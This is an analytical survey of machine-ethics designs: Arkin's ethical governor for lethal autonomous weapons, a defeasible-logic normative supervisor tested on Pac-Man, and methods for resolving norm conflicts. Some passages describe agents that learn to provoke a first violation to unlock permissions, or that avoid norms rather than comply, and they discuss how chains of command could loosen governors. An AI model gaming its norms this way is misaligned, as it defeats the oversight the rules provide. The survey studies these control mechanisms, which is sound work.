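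The memory has two stores. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which apply to every mission, and the design requires "two-key" permission to change them. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which are orders on when and where a force may or must fight. These rules can add prohibitions, and they are the only source of obligations.

A constraint interpreter, written in Lisp as a logic interpreter in the prototype, evaluates the active rules against the blackboard. If the rules allow an attack, the collateral damage estimator looks for the way to carry it out with the least harm to civilians and buildings. The last part, the lethality permitter, controls access to the weapons. When it receives a suppression message, it removes the lethal part of the action and the robot resumes its mission.

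### The decision rule

The governor permits an attack only if four conditions hold together. Let D mean that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, where the required level is a threshold that people set before the mission. Let f₁ … fₘ be the active prohibitions and o₁ … oₙ the active obligations, and let R mean that a proportionate way to attack exists. Then:

permit = D ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬fₘ) ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ oₙ) ∧ R

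The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. It applies this rule only while the robot is authorized to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and a person has assumed responsibility. If a constraint stops the attack, the governor reports that constraint to the planning system and the operator. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor notifies friendly forces to take the target prisoner.

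This is stricter than weak permission, since the governor also requires an obligation to fire. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan defend this requirement on grounds of responsibility, because the operator can read every obligation before the mission and so knows exactly what could lead the robot to shoot.

Because of this design, omissions have opposite effects in the two kinds of rule. If an obligation is missing, the robot holds its fire when its commanders wanted it to attack, whereas if a prohibition is missing, only the proportionality check is left to stop an unlawful attack. A missing label is presumably as dangerous as a missing rule, because if the evidence generator fails to post that a landmark is near, the formula for cultural property is false and blocks nothing.

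When norms conflict, any true prohibition stops the attack, whatever the obligations require. Arkin and his group thought simple logic was enough because the laws of war and the rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they require and forbid. They suggest that deontic logic would suit healthcare better, where the reasoning has to go deeper. With the simple logic, whoever writes the rules must write every exception into a formula by hand.

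### How the governor weighs collateral damage

Proportionality requires that the damage done by an act of war not be excessive relative to its purpose. The estimator starts with the weapon most likely to succeed and considers each position from which it could be released. It checks the prohibitions again for each position, because an attack on a legitimate target can still damage a protected building. It then estimates the casualties and structural damage, and keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high, it moves to a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, the governor suppresses the attack.

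The 2009 pseudocode for the main algorithm omitted the case where the search fails. It went straight from "optimize proportionality" to "engage target", although in the accompanying text the governor suppressed the attack in that case. Arkin and colleagues' version has an explicit branch for it.

The upper limit depends on the target's military necessity, a priority from 1 to 5. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that a human assigns this priority. The prototype used the following limits, which its designers called purely hypothetical.

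| Military necessity | Most collateral damage tolerated |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

At level 5 the table rules nothing out. The prohibitions still apply, so the governor would reject an attack that damages a hospital, but it would accept high civilian losses elsewhere.

### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's group tested the prototype in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. In the test scenario, an unmanned aircraft flies a set route over an area with two kill zones. Inside those zones, it may attack groups of enemy soldiers, tanks and small convoys. These targets have a necessity of 2, so only low collateral damage is acceptable.

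In one scenario, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator posts that the target is in a kill zone, that the robot has discriminated it, that it is a group of soldiers, and that it is near a cultural landmark. Because of the landmark, the prohibition on cultural property evaluates to true, so the interpreter sends a suppression message. The planning system receives the constraint that caused the suppression. The governor does not go on to check whether it has an obligation to attack or estimate how much damage an attack would do.

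The scene re-enacts a real event. As Arkin and colleagues note, the Associated Press reported in September 2006 that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor used a rule and a label that its designers had supplied for such cases, and its output matched the decision people had already made.

The convoy scenario runs through the rest of the algorithm. A convoy is in the other kill zone, with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition forbids targeting the convoy, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is true. The estimator then searches for a release position. It rejects one where the blast would damage the hospital, because that violates a prohibition. It also rejects one where the blast would damage the apartment building, because the harm would exceed what the table allows.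 It selects a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

The governor permits this attack because people judged in advance that the convoy's necessity is 2 and that the possible deaths in the taxi count as "low" collateral damage. If they had set the necessity at 1 or classed those deaths as "medium", the same program would have suppressed the attack.

### What the demonstrations can support

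The published evidence for the governor consists of these two demonstrations. They show that the program makes the decision its designers intended when it has correct labels. They do not measure how often it misses violations or blocks permissible actions, and both the weapon data in the simulation and the damage limits were hypothetical.

Arkin's group built the controller by hand instead of training it, and set it to attack every enemy target it identified so that the governor would have something to stop. This is a fair test of whether the governor can block an attack, but it doesn't show how a trained policy would behave under the governor. Arkin told Weng that the military work generally excluded machine learning for fear that a robot would start to generalize its targets in the field.

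The largest assumption is that the aircraft has accurate labels for which people are enemy soldiers, as it did in the simulation. Arkin and colleagues state that sufficiently accurate discrimination is beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expect machines to eventually do it better than people. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin describes the research as "baby-steps" and does not claim that the prototype could be used in the field.

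In a later project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues turn the convoy scene into a test case. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* proposes simulating many variants of a mission and scoring a weapon system on them. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means minimal legal compliance as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean improvement on that baseline. An added letter marks abilities that go beyond the law, such as deliberately reducing civilian harm. The simulations would supply the variation that the 2009 demonstrations lacked, but the paper reports no scores.

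### Who can overrule the governor

The wider design includes a responsibility advisor, a program that briefs the operator before a mission. As Arkin and colleagues describe it, the advisor checks the operator's authorization and date of training, lets the operator select a mission, and presents each obligation in plain English, followed by related cases from the news. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility. In a feasibility test, an experimenter played an untrained user, and the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. It was still unknown whether such briefings make operators follow the law more closely.

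Operators can also override the governor during a mission. Two people must separately authorize an attack that it has forbidden. The system explains each violated constraint, the operator checks it off, and a notice goes to military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator can immediately stop an attack that the governor has allowed. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override for forbidden attacks, since the system could then err only by not firing.

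They combine the two signals with an exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true:

final permission = governor's permission XOR operator's override

This formula is hazardous on its own. Suppose an operator overrides the governor's permission in order to stop an attack, and the governor then withdraws that permission because the target has moved close to a hospital. The override signal is still on, so the formula gives permission to fire. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the software applied it to every change from "do not fire" to "fire", whatever caused the change. A separate stop signal that can only block firing would be safer.

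### Can a robot tell whom it may attack?

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody has built yet. He gives three reasons why robots can't distinguish civilians from combatants. Their sensors may establish that something is a human being, but not much more. The law also offers no definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into code. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian as somebody who is not a combatant. Even with good sensors, a robot would lack the awareness of its surroundings that soldiers use to interpret what they see.

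The governor's prototype had a logic interpreter, so Sharkey's claim that the governor has no inference engine is overstated. But the interpreter only matches ready-made assertions against formulas. It cannot infer that a man carrying a rifle is guarding his sheep unless somebody has written a label for that.

Human Rights Watch (2012) reached a similar conclusion, that fully autonomous robots would be incapable of meeting the standards of humanitarian law. Arkin replies that saying something cannot be built does not make it impossible. He concedes that recognizing targets, and people who have surrendered or are wounded, remains a profound technical challenge, and he expects no solution soon. However, he judges robots against the conduct of human soldiers rather than against perfection. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It also feels no anger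 or fear, and it need not force new information to fit existing beliefs, an error he links to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

These advantages are plausible, but most of them matter only once the labels are good enough. A robot that holds its fire whenever it is unsure will spare civilians if it can tell when it is unsure. Nobody in this exchange offers measurements comparing robots with soldiers on the same missions. *Robots and respect* raises a different problem with the human standard, arguing that the step from "better than soldiers usually do" to "ethical to use" relies on a controversial, essentially consequentialist moral theory, which judges acts by their results.

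Arkin also narrows the claim by recommending such weapons only for high-intensity war between states and for specialized tasks, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarized zone. *Robots and respect* agrees that narrow domains may make discrimination much easier. But a narrow mission can still take place among civilians, as in the convoy scenario, where a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi are close by.

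### Is proportionality a calculation?

Sharkey separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage, and the US military already had software for it. The hard problem is deciding whether to use force at all, given the likely civilian deaths and the expected military advantage. In his example, 200 children are near a target, and the software picks a munition that kills 50 of them. The attack may still be indefensible even though the software has solved the easy problem.

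The governor's search over weapons and positions addresses the easy problem. For the hard problem, it relies on the table of limits, which people filled in beforehand with hypothetical values. This supports Sharkey's view that the decision is a human judgement, although it also shows that people can make part of that judgement before the mission. They cannot foresee everything relevant to it, such as whether an attack will turn the local population against them.

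### Is a governor the right idea?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias objects to the concept of an ethical governor. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he argues that the steam engine is a misleading model because it involves no clash of interests. An engine's owner wants it to run at a safe speed and has no reason to tamper with the governor, but an army that wants to win a battle may have reason to loosen a device that stops its robots from firing. Matthias concludes that the proposed design makes effective control impossible.

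Arkin's design guards against some of this pressure by requiring two keys to change the encoded laws of war and by reporting overrides automatically. These measures make tampering harder for a lone operator, but they offer much less protection if the whole chain of command wants the rules loosened, because the same organization holds both keys and writes the rules of engagement.

Matthias also objects that the governor treats morality as using negative feedback to correct deviations from a reference action, and so leaves out conscience and dissent. The feedback description fits a steam engine's governor, which continually measures and adjusts speed, better than it fits the ethical governor, which accepts, changes or rejects individual actions. His point about dissent is stronger, because the ethical governor can block an attack that breaks one of its rules but has no mechanism for objecting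 to the rules.

Another criticism is that the design confuses laws, rules of just war, terms of engagement and moral rules. To critics who doubt that rules can capture the law, Arkin replies that he never tried to capture all of it. He told Weng that doing so is impossible for now, and that designers should encode only the rules relevant to a narrow situation. This reduces the number of rules, but people must then recognize when a mission has left the situation the rules were written for. In the later readiness project, Arkin and colleagues come closer to Matthias's view of the difference between law and morality. They treat legal compliance as a baseline and discuss cases beyond it, such as when the law may allow a soldier to shoot a child soldier but another course might be open.

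### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin's group later adapted the governor to healthcare. Early Parkinson's disease can cause facial masking, a loss of movement in the face that makes a patient's feelings hard to read and can damage the relationship with a caregiver. The "intervening ethical governor" runs on a robot that watches the patient and caregiver. Its rules come from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war, and it intervenes when, for example, either person starts to yell or leaves the room.

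This governor monitors people and responds to what they do, while the military governor blocks the robot's own actions. It still depends on labelling, and Arkin told Weng that the hard part is recognizing when somebody's dignity, particularly the patient's, is threatened. In early 2017 his group was testing the system with people aged 50 or older but had not yet tried it with Parkinson's patients.

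## Reasoning with exceptions in the normative supervisor

In the ethical governor's simple logic, an exception to a ban has to be part of the ban's formula. For example, if a hospital bans its staff from opening patient file X unless they treat the patient, the formula would be "opens file X AND NOT treats the patient", and every further exception would make it longer. Standard deontic logic allows separate rules but cannot handle conflicts between them, because one of its axioms is O(p) → ¬O(¬p). If the hospital adds a duty to open the file in an emergency, the ban and the duty contradict each other as soon as an emergency occurs, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

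The normative supervisor instead uses defeasible deontic logic, which Guido Governatori, one of the supervisor's four designers, helped develop. In a defeasible logic, new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, so the hospital can leave its general ban as it is and add each exception as a separate rule.

### Rules, defeaters and priorities

A rule consists of conditions, an arrow and a conclusion. Neufeld and colleagues use three kinds of arrow.

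- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. If its conditions hold, so does its conclusion. The rule that puts a ghost on (2,4) in range to the north of Pac-Man on (2,3) is strict.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) supports its conclusion unless something defeats it. The ban on eating ghosts is defeasible, as a precaution in case somebody later adds a rule that conflicts with it.
- A defeater (⇝) can block a conclusion but never establish one. Permissions take this form.

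A subscript on the arrow shows what sort of conclusion follows. With C, for constitutive, the conclusion is a fact. With O it is an obligation, so ⇒O ¬open leads to O(¬open). A superiority relation, written >, settles conflicts between particular pairs of rules. A defeasible theory combines all of these:

D = ⟨F, R_O, R_C, >⟩

F is the set of facts, R_O contains the regulative rules and R_C the constitutive ones.

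An action can be weakly permitted just because nobody thought to forbid it. A defeater gives strong permission, which is an explicit exception to a ban.

### How the prover establishes an obligation

A proof of O(p) has three phases.

1. Argument. The prover needs a strict or defeasible rule for p whose conditions all hold.
2. Counter-argument. It collects every rule against p, including defeaters.
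3. Rebuttal. Each rule against p must fail, either because one of its conditions does not hold or because a stronger rule for p applies.

The fuller definition in Neufeld also requires that strict rules do not already establish O(¬p). If strict rules establish O(p), the prover can skip the three phases.

The hospital's norm base might contain three rules and one priority:

- r1: ⇒O ¬open (nobody may open file X)
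- r2: treats ⇝O open (those who treat the patient may open it)
- r3: emergency ⇒O open (in an emergency, staff must open it)
- r3 > r1

Suppose a doctor is not treating the patient and there is no emergency. To prove O(¬open), the prover starts with r1, which always applies because it has no conditions. The opposing rules, r2 and r3, do not apply in this case, so the ban stands.

If the doctor does treat the patient, r2 applies and blocks the ban, since no rule for ¬open is stronger than r2. The prover cannot establish O(open) either, because a defeater cannot serve as an argument. The doctor may therefore open the file but does not have to.

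In an emergency, r3 provides an argument for O(open). The general ban, r1, counts against it, but r3 is stronger, so the prover derives O(open). This time the doctor has a duty to open the file.

If r1 were strict, the ban would hold despite both the exception and the emergency. If the hospital did not declare r3 > r1, the two rules would block each other in an emergency, and the prover would derive neither the ban nor the duty. A monitor that removes only provably forbidden actions would then let the doctor open the file but would not require it.

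### Why the proofs take linear time

The time needed to compute all conclusions grows in proportion to the size of the theory, which Neufeld and colleagues measure as the number of rules plus the number of times that propositions or their negations occur in them. Neufeld sketches the proof, which relies on a result by Michael Maher. The first stage rewrites defeaters and priorities as ordinary rules, which takes linear time. The prover can then compute the conclusions by counting the unsettled conditions in each rule. Whenever it settles a proposition, it goes through the rules that mention it, lowering a rule's count if the condition holds and removing the rule if the condition fails. The prover processes each occurrence only once.

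This works because no rule contains an "or", so the prover does not have to try combinations of possibilities. Twenty yes-or-no propositions have more than a million combinations.

A theory can still be very large, because the logic has no variables and a rule about Pac-Man's position needs a separate copy for every cell. Writing out all the range rules in advance would take up to 11,000 rules for two ghosts. SPINdle, the supervisor's open-source theorem prover, can handle up to 10,000 rules with less than 50 MB of memory, according to Neufeld, but it takes up to three seconds to process theories with thousands of rules, which would be far too slow before every move.

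The supervisor avoids this delay by generating only the rules for the current positions. In the vegan tests, run on a laptop, the proofs took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most. In the rare cases where every move broke a norm, the supervisor had to evaluate each move separately, which took 45.6 milliseconds on average and up to 114. A robot that must act every 50 milliseconds would usually finish checking in time but would miss its deadline on the slowest checks.

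### From the state of the game to a list of moves

On each pass through the monitoring loop, SPINdle classifies every proposition as provable or refutable, both as a fact and as an obligation. The supervisor ignores conclusions that do not concern an available move and removes each move a for which SPINdle has proved O(¬a). The policy then chooses among the remaining moves.

If A(s) is the set of available moves in state s, the supervised policy is:

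π_N(s) = argmax Q(s, a), over all a in A(s) for which the theory does not prove O(¬a)

When no move is left, the supervisor falls back on a "lesser evil" score.

An exception can affect this list without mentioning any move. The first version of "vegetarian" Pac-Man came from deleting the rule about orange ghosts. Neufeld also tried keeping the full ban and adding a permission to eat orange ghosts. When a scared orange ghost is in range to the north, the permission blocks the obligation not to eat it. One condition of the rule that would have forbidden North is then not met, so North stays on the list. If the scared blue ghost is also in range to the north, the ban on eating blue ghosts still rules out the move. Adding the permission gave the same results as deleting the rule.

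Duties to act require additional rules. Because Pac-Man can make only one move at a time, an obligation to go East has to count as a prohibition on all other moves. Neufeld tested an overriding duty by requiring Pac-Man to eat an orange ghost whenever one was in range, with priority over the ban. The published result is hard to interpret because the reported average is only 0.034 orange ghosts per game, against 0.79 under the permission, yet the mean scores are almost identical, at 1343.5 and 1343.8. Eating that many fewer ghosts should have lowered the mean score by about 150 points. The 0.034 figure also appears in the results for a different norm base, so it may be a copying error.

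### When several actions would fulfil a duty

The filter has trouble with duties that an agent can fulfil in more than one way. Suppose a hospital's software agent must report an incident, and either an email or a phone call counts as reporting. The agent must then email or call, but the logic has no "or" to express this. If one rule derives O(email) from O(report) and another derives O(call) from it, both actions become obligatory. Since the agent can do only one thing at a time, each obligation also forbids the other action.

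Neufeld's alternative is to test each action by assuming that the agent takes it. The supervisor adds the action to the facts, runs the prover and checks for unmet obligations. The email and the call both pass, because each counts as reporting. Waiting fails because it leaves O(report) unmet. This version needs a prover run for every available action, whereas the original usually needs only one per time step. Neufeld kept the original for the Pac-Man tests because it was faster.

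The test case for the alternative was a small game in which a merchant collects wood and ore on the way to market. The merchant must be environmentally friendly, and both cutting wood and picking it up count as deforestation. As an exception, the merchant may take wood if it has none yet. In the path that Neufeld shows, the merchant took one piece of wood, then left the other trees alone and kept collecting ore.

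The way this exception is encoded could cause missed violations. When the permission applies, a defeater stops the prover from concluding that the merchant picks up the wood, even though the merchant does. This prevents the prover from deriving deforestation, but also any other consequence of picking up the wood. If another rule counted taking wood from private land as theft, the prover would miss the theft. The exception for orange ghosts avoids this problem because it applies to eating the orange ghost, not to the move north.

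### Results with the vegan norm base

For the main tests, Neufeld and colleagues trained each policy on 250 games and then ran it for 1000 games with the supervisor and 1000 without.

| Policy | Supervisor | Games won | Mean score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | No | 90.9% | 1607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hungry | Yes | 90.7% | 1209.86 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
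| Safe | No | 90.5% | 1208.11 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Safe | Yes | 91.4% | 1216.67 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

The supervisor lowered the hungry policy's mean score by 398 points. About 339 of those points were lost because the policy ate fewer ghosts, and the rest presumably because of detours. The supervised policy scored 1708 points in its best game. Pac-Man can score at most 1370 without eating ghosts, so he must have eaten at least two in that game. Neufeld checked the violation reports and found that Pac-Man had eaten ghosts only when he had no compliant move.

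In the first test, in 2021, Neufeld and colleagues ran the supervised hungry policy for 100 games, and it ate no ghosts. At the rate in the later test, it would have eaten about four. Luck may explain some of the difference, but the policies also differed, because the earlier one had trained on only 100 games.

These results are better evidence about filtering than about reasoning with exceptions. The vegan norm base contains only prohibitions, so its rules never conflict and its superiority relation is empty. A short program that listed the moves towards scared ghosts would have produced the same behaviour. The permission to eat orange ghosts tests the logic better, as do two norm bases in which an exception depends on what Pac-Man has already done.

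### Permissions that follow a violation

Under the "all or nothing" norm base, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but once he has eaten one, he may eat any ghost for the rest of the game. Under "switch", he may eat only ghosts of a colour he has already eaten, so if he has eaten only a blue ghost, he must still not eat orange ones.

The supervisor needs a memory to apply these rules, because the current positions do not show whether Pac-Man ate a ghost earlier. Neufeld and colleagues therefore added facts that persist from one time step to the next. When Pac-Man eats a blue ghost, the fact violated_blue enters the theory and stays there. The exceptions are then defeaters, one for each colour X:

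- All or nothing: violated ⇝O eat(pacman, X ghost)
- Switch: violated_X ⇝O eat(pacman, X ghost)

In the first of these, "violated" is true if Pac-Man has eaten a ghost of either colour. The table compares 1000 games under each norm base with the vegan test, all played with the hungry policy.

| Norm base | Violations | Ghosts eaten | Games won | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 43 | 43 | 90.7% | 1209.86 |
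| All or nothing | 55 | 97 | 91.4% | 1231.7 |
| Switch | 57 | 68 | 90.6% | 1215.83 |

The exceptions worked as intended. Under "all or nothing", the permission covered 42 of the 97 ghosts, and under "switch" it covered 11 of the 68. In the logs for "switch", no game had more than one violation, although the norm base made two possible.

Neufeld and colleagues were more concerned that violations had become more frequent. They suggest that the permissions let Pac-Man collect more rewards after a violation, so he learned to get into situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. The evidence for this is weak, because differences of 12 and 14 violations are not much larger than the standard error of about 10 expected from chance alone. The explanation also requires that Pac-Man kept learning while the supervisor was running, whereas the 2021 design attaches the supervisor to a policy that has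 finished training. If the policy was fixed, the extra rewards could not have changed it.

However, an agent that learned under the "all or nothing" rules would have a reason to seek a first violation, because it gives Pac-Man access to as many as three more ghosts, worth 600 points.

### What a small closed game leaves open

Even within Pac-Man, whether the supervisor leaves the win rate nearly unchanged depends on the maze. Neufeld repeated the vegan test on a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost and 11 food pellets. The supervised agent ate no ghosts, but it won only 46.6% of its games, compared with 68.5% without the supervisor, and its mean score fell from 441.71 to 25.22. Neufeld attributes this to the small grid having few safe places, so losing one option is more likely to be fatal. In the larger maze, Pac-Man can usually go round a ghost.

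There are at most five moves to check, so the supervisor can also evaluate each one. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the game offers few opportunities to work with meaningful ethical norms. They expected the supervisor to scale poorly to applications that must process large amounts of data very quickly.

Finally, the logic treats every fact as certain. It cannot express that a ghost is probably scared, so any uncertainty must be resolved before the prover runs. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a different deontic logic, designed for agents in environments that involve chance, and its norms can refer to probabilities. That logic does not yet handle conflicts between norms, which defeasible logic can settle with a single priority.

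## Deciding between conflicting norms

Somebody must declare a priority such as r3 > r1 before it can settle a conflict, and there are several ways to do so. An example from *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) makes them easier to compare. A vacuum-cleaning robot finds broken glass in one room while a person in the next room is on the phone. The robot must not talk to people during their calls, but it must also not let anybody get injured, and the person may later walk onto the glass.

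### Exceptions, clashes and different authorities

Suppose the householder's rule is "do not interrupt a call, except to warn of danger". The rule's author foresaw the overlap and included an exception for it, so there is no conflict and the robot warns.

Suppose instead that the household has two separate rules, "do not interrupt calls" and "warn people of danger". The robot can obey both on most days, and they clash only when a danger coincides with a call. Kasenberg and Scheutz take their definition of such a conflict from the philosopher Lou Goble:

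O(φ) ∧ O(ψ) ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

Two norms conflict when one makes φ obligatory and the other makes ψ obligatory, but φ and ψ cannot both hold, written ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ). Whoever wrote the rules may not have noticed the conflict, and so may not have specified which norm takes priority.

In a third case, the householder wrote the rule about calls and the manufacturer wrote the rule about danger. Each set of rules may be consistent, but it is unclear whether either author has the authority to rank the other's rules. People must decide whose priorities count before a priority can settle this case.

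### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Standard deontic logic fails when duties conflict, partly because of the axiom O(p) → ¬O(¬p). Two other principles cause trouble even without that axiom. The first is that if p and q are each obligatory, then "p and q" is obligatory. The second is that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. Using both, we can prove in four steps that if p and ¬p are each obligatory, then everything is obligatory.

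1. The two rules give O(warn) and O(¬warn).
2. By the first principle, O(warn ∧ ¬warn).
3. A contradiction implies every statement, including "the robot smashes the window".
4. By the second principle, O(smash the window).

Logicians call this normative explosion. The same steps also prove that the robot is forbidden to smash the window, and forbidden to do anything else. A monitor that removed every forbidden action would leave the robot with no actions to choose from.

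Dropping either principle can avoid the explosion, but both seem reasonable. Without the first, duties to dock and to send a report don't imply a duty to do both, and without the second, a duty to clean both rooms doesn't imply a duty to clean the first. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that every known fix weakens some principle that had seemed self-evident. Avoiding the explosion also doesn't settle whether the robot should warn the person.

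### Priorities between pairs of rules

In the normative supervisor's defeasible logic, the scene needs two rules and a priority:

- q: call ⇒O ¬warn
- w: glass ⇒O warn
- w > q

The prover derives O(warn). People have to decide which rule takes priority only for pairs of rules that can conflict. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, but probably few of these ever conflict.

Priorities between rules don't depend on degree. The rule about glass takes precedence whether there is one splinter under a sofa or a shattered pane across the doorway, unless somebody writes that difference into the rules' conditions.

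### Weights and exchange rates

Kasenberg and Scheutz propose deciding between norms by a preference order first, and by numerical weights where the order does not rank one norm above another. Their simulation uses only weights: 40,000 for not letting people be injured, 200 for not damaging the robot, 5 for not interrupting calls and 1 for keeping the rooms clean. At each time step, the robot can suspend a norm for a penalty equal to its weight. Each step into the future multiplies the penalty by 0.99. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty.

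| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore the glass for one step | 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001 |
| Vacuum up the glass, which damages the robot | 200 |
| Warn the person and leave the glass | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96 |

The chance that the person changes rooms is 0.125, and the chance that the call is still going on when the robot arrives is 0.8. The robot interrupts the call. In another scenario, where it cannot warn anybody, it vacuums up the glass even though this causes damage.

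Of the 103.96 points, 100 come from leaving the floor dirty forever and less than 4 from the interruption. If the multiplier were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the dirty floor would account for 200 points, and the robot would choose to damage itself instead of warning the person. A setting that looks purely technical can therefore determine how the robot resolves the conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves say that giving future violations less weight is debatable.

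Weights also determine how many violations of one norm are as bad as a single violation of another. If interrupting a call has a weight of 5 and causing an injury has a weight of 40,000, one injury is as bad as 8,000 interrupted calls, and the person who chose the weights may not have intended that comparison.

The robot's planner makes these calculations, although a separate monitor could rank actions by the same weights. The planner needs the probability of every outcome. It also chooses at each step whether to keep or suspend each norm, so 20 norms would multiply its options by more than a million. The four simulated scenarios are a proof of concept.

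### Why a strict ranking can leave only one norm

Under a strict lexicographic ranking, the agent compares plans by the top norm alone and considers the second norm only to break a tie, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. If preventing injury ranks first, no number of interrupted calls can outweigh even a tiny increase in the risk of injury.

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, a 2026 conference paper by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, illustrates the problem with a self-driving car. If avoiding collisions ranks first and the car cannot collide with anything in its garage, it will never leave. When outcomes are partly random, two plans rarely tie exactly on the top norm, so the agent may ignore every other norm and its task.

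Their remedy is to give each policy a score:

score = average reward / highest possible reward + Σ b^w(i) · fᵢ

Here fᵢ is 1 if the policy never violates norm i and falls towards 0 as violations increase. The exponent w(i) is the norm's rank, and norms may share a rank. The designers choose b. If some policy satisfies the strict ranking, a large enough b will select it. A smaller b lets a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher-ranked one.

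As an invented example, suppose the car's only norm has rank 1. A parked car has f = 1 and no reward, so it scores b. A car that drives has f = 0.999 and the full reward, so it scores 0.999b + 1. Driving scores higher if b is below 1,000, and Neufeld and colleagues set b to 10.

One approach applies the norms during training, without a runtime filter. Each violation subtracts a penalty from the reward, and a search over 100 combinations of penalties finds the one whose policies score best. It was tested on a smaller Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets. One norm base combined the "vegan" ban on eating ghosts with a higher-ranked duty, called "hungry", to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. A sensible compromise is to eat exactly one ghost per game.

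The table gives results for two learning algorithms. DQN uses a neural network to estimate Q-values, while PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Each row averages 20 policies, with 10,000 games per policy.

| Norm base | Algorithm | Games that broke "hungry" | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 64.7% | 3.71* | 84.2% |
| None | PPO | 72.7% | 3.64* | 85.2% |
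| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% |
| Hungry and vegetarian | DQN | 17.3% | 0.21 | 89.4% |
| Hungry and vegetarian | PPO | 4.8% | 0.40 | 86.4% |

*Counted by the vegan rule.

PPO came close to the compromise. DQN rarely ate a ghost, but it broke the duty in only 40.6% of games. So it must have avoided both violations in about half of its games, presumably because the game ended before the score reached 100. This could be norm avoidance, where an agent prevents a norm from applying instead of complying with it, or the policy may simply have lost early.

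The vegetarian norm base permits eating blue ghosts, so eating one fulfils the duty without breaking the ban. With another set of penalties, DQN broke the duty in 7.8% of these games and ate 0.05 forbidden ghosts per game. Neufeld and colleagues also took the policies from their search on this norm base and rescored them with other values of b. Raising b slightly improved compliance with "hungry" but made compliance with the vegetarian norm much worse, which supports their case against a strict ranking.

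With the vegan ban alone, the policies ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game, a better result than the normative supervisor's in its larger maze. But training from screen images failed on every norm base that combined "hungry" with a ban.

### Advisers that argue for different stakeholders

When rules come from different authorities, people may not agree on how to rank them. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes giving each stakeholder an adviser, a program that generates arguments from that stakeholder's norms. In the scene with the glass, the householder's adviser would generate an argument against a warning because of the call, and the manufacturer's would generate one for a warning because of the danger. These arguments attack each other, but if a sensor shows that the room with the glass is locked, this fact defeats the manufacturer's argument. The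 robot then stays quiet without anyone having to rank the two rules.

Facts don't settle every case. In Liao and colleagues' example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The law's adviser recommends alerting the police, the family's adviser recommends telling only the parents, and the manufacturer's adviser recommends protecting the customers' privacy. An observation that the use is recreational rules out the argument that it is medical, but two sets of compatible arguments remain, one for calling the police and one against.

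The system then compares the values behind each set. In the example, legality ranks highest, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers and health. A "democratic" comparison prefers a set if, for each value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. The case for calling the police wins because it includes legality. An "elitist" comparison uses only the lowest-ranked value in each set. Both sets include health, which ranks last, so they tie. The designers therefore have to supply both the order of values and a method for comparing sets, and the choice of method can determine whether the house reaches a decision.

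*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) developed the design further. The advisor first checks whether the arguments settle the matter. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms and knowledge. If that also fails, it uses rules about which stakeholder prevails in the given context.

### The π-NoCCHIO taxi

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) moves the debate into training. In his system, π-NoCCHIO, the advisers judge each state the agent reaches. Suppose a taxi has stopped on the road, where stopping is forbidden. The taxi company's adviser argues that taxis are exempt, and the law's adviser replies that there is a parking spot nearby. The reply defeats the exemption, so the ban applies and the agent receives a violation signal of −1. If two arguments attack each other, a preference order over the stakeholders decides between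 them.

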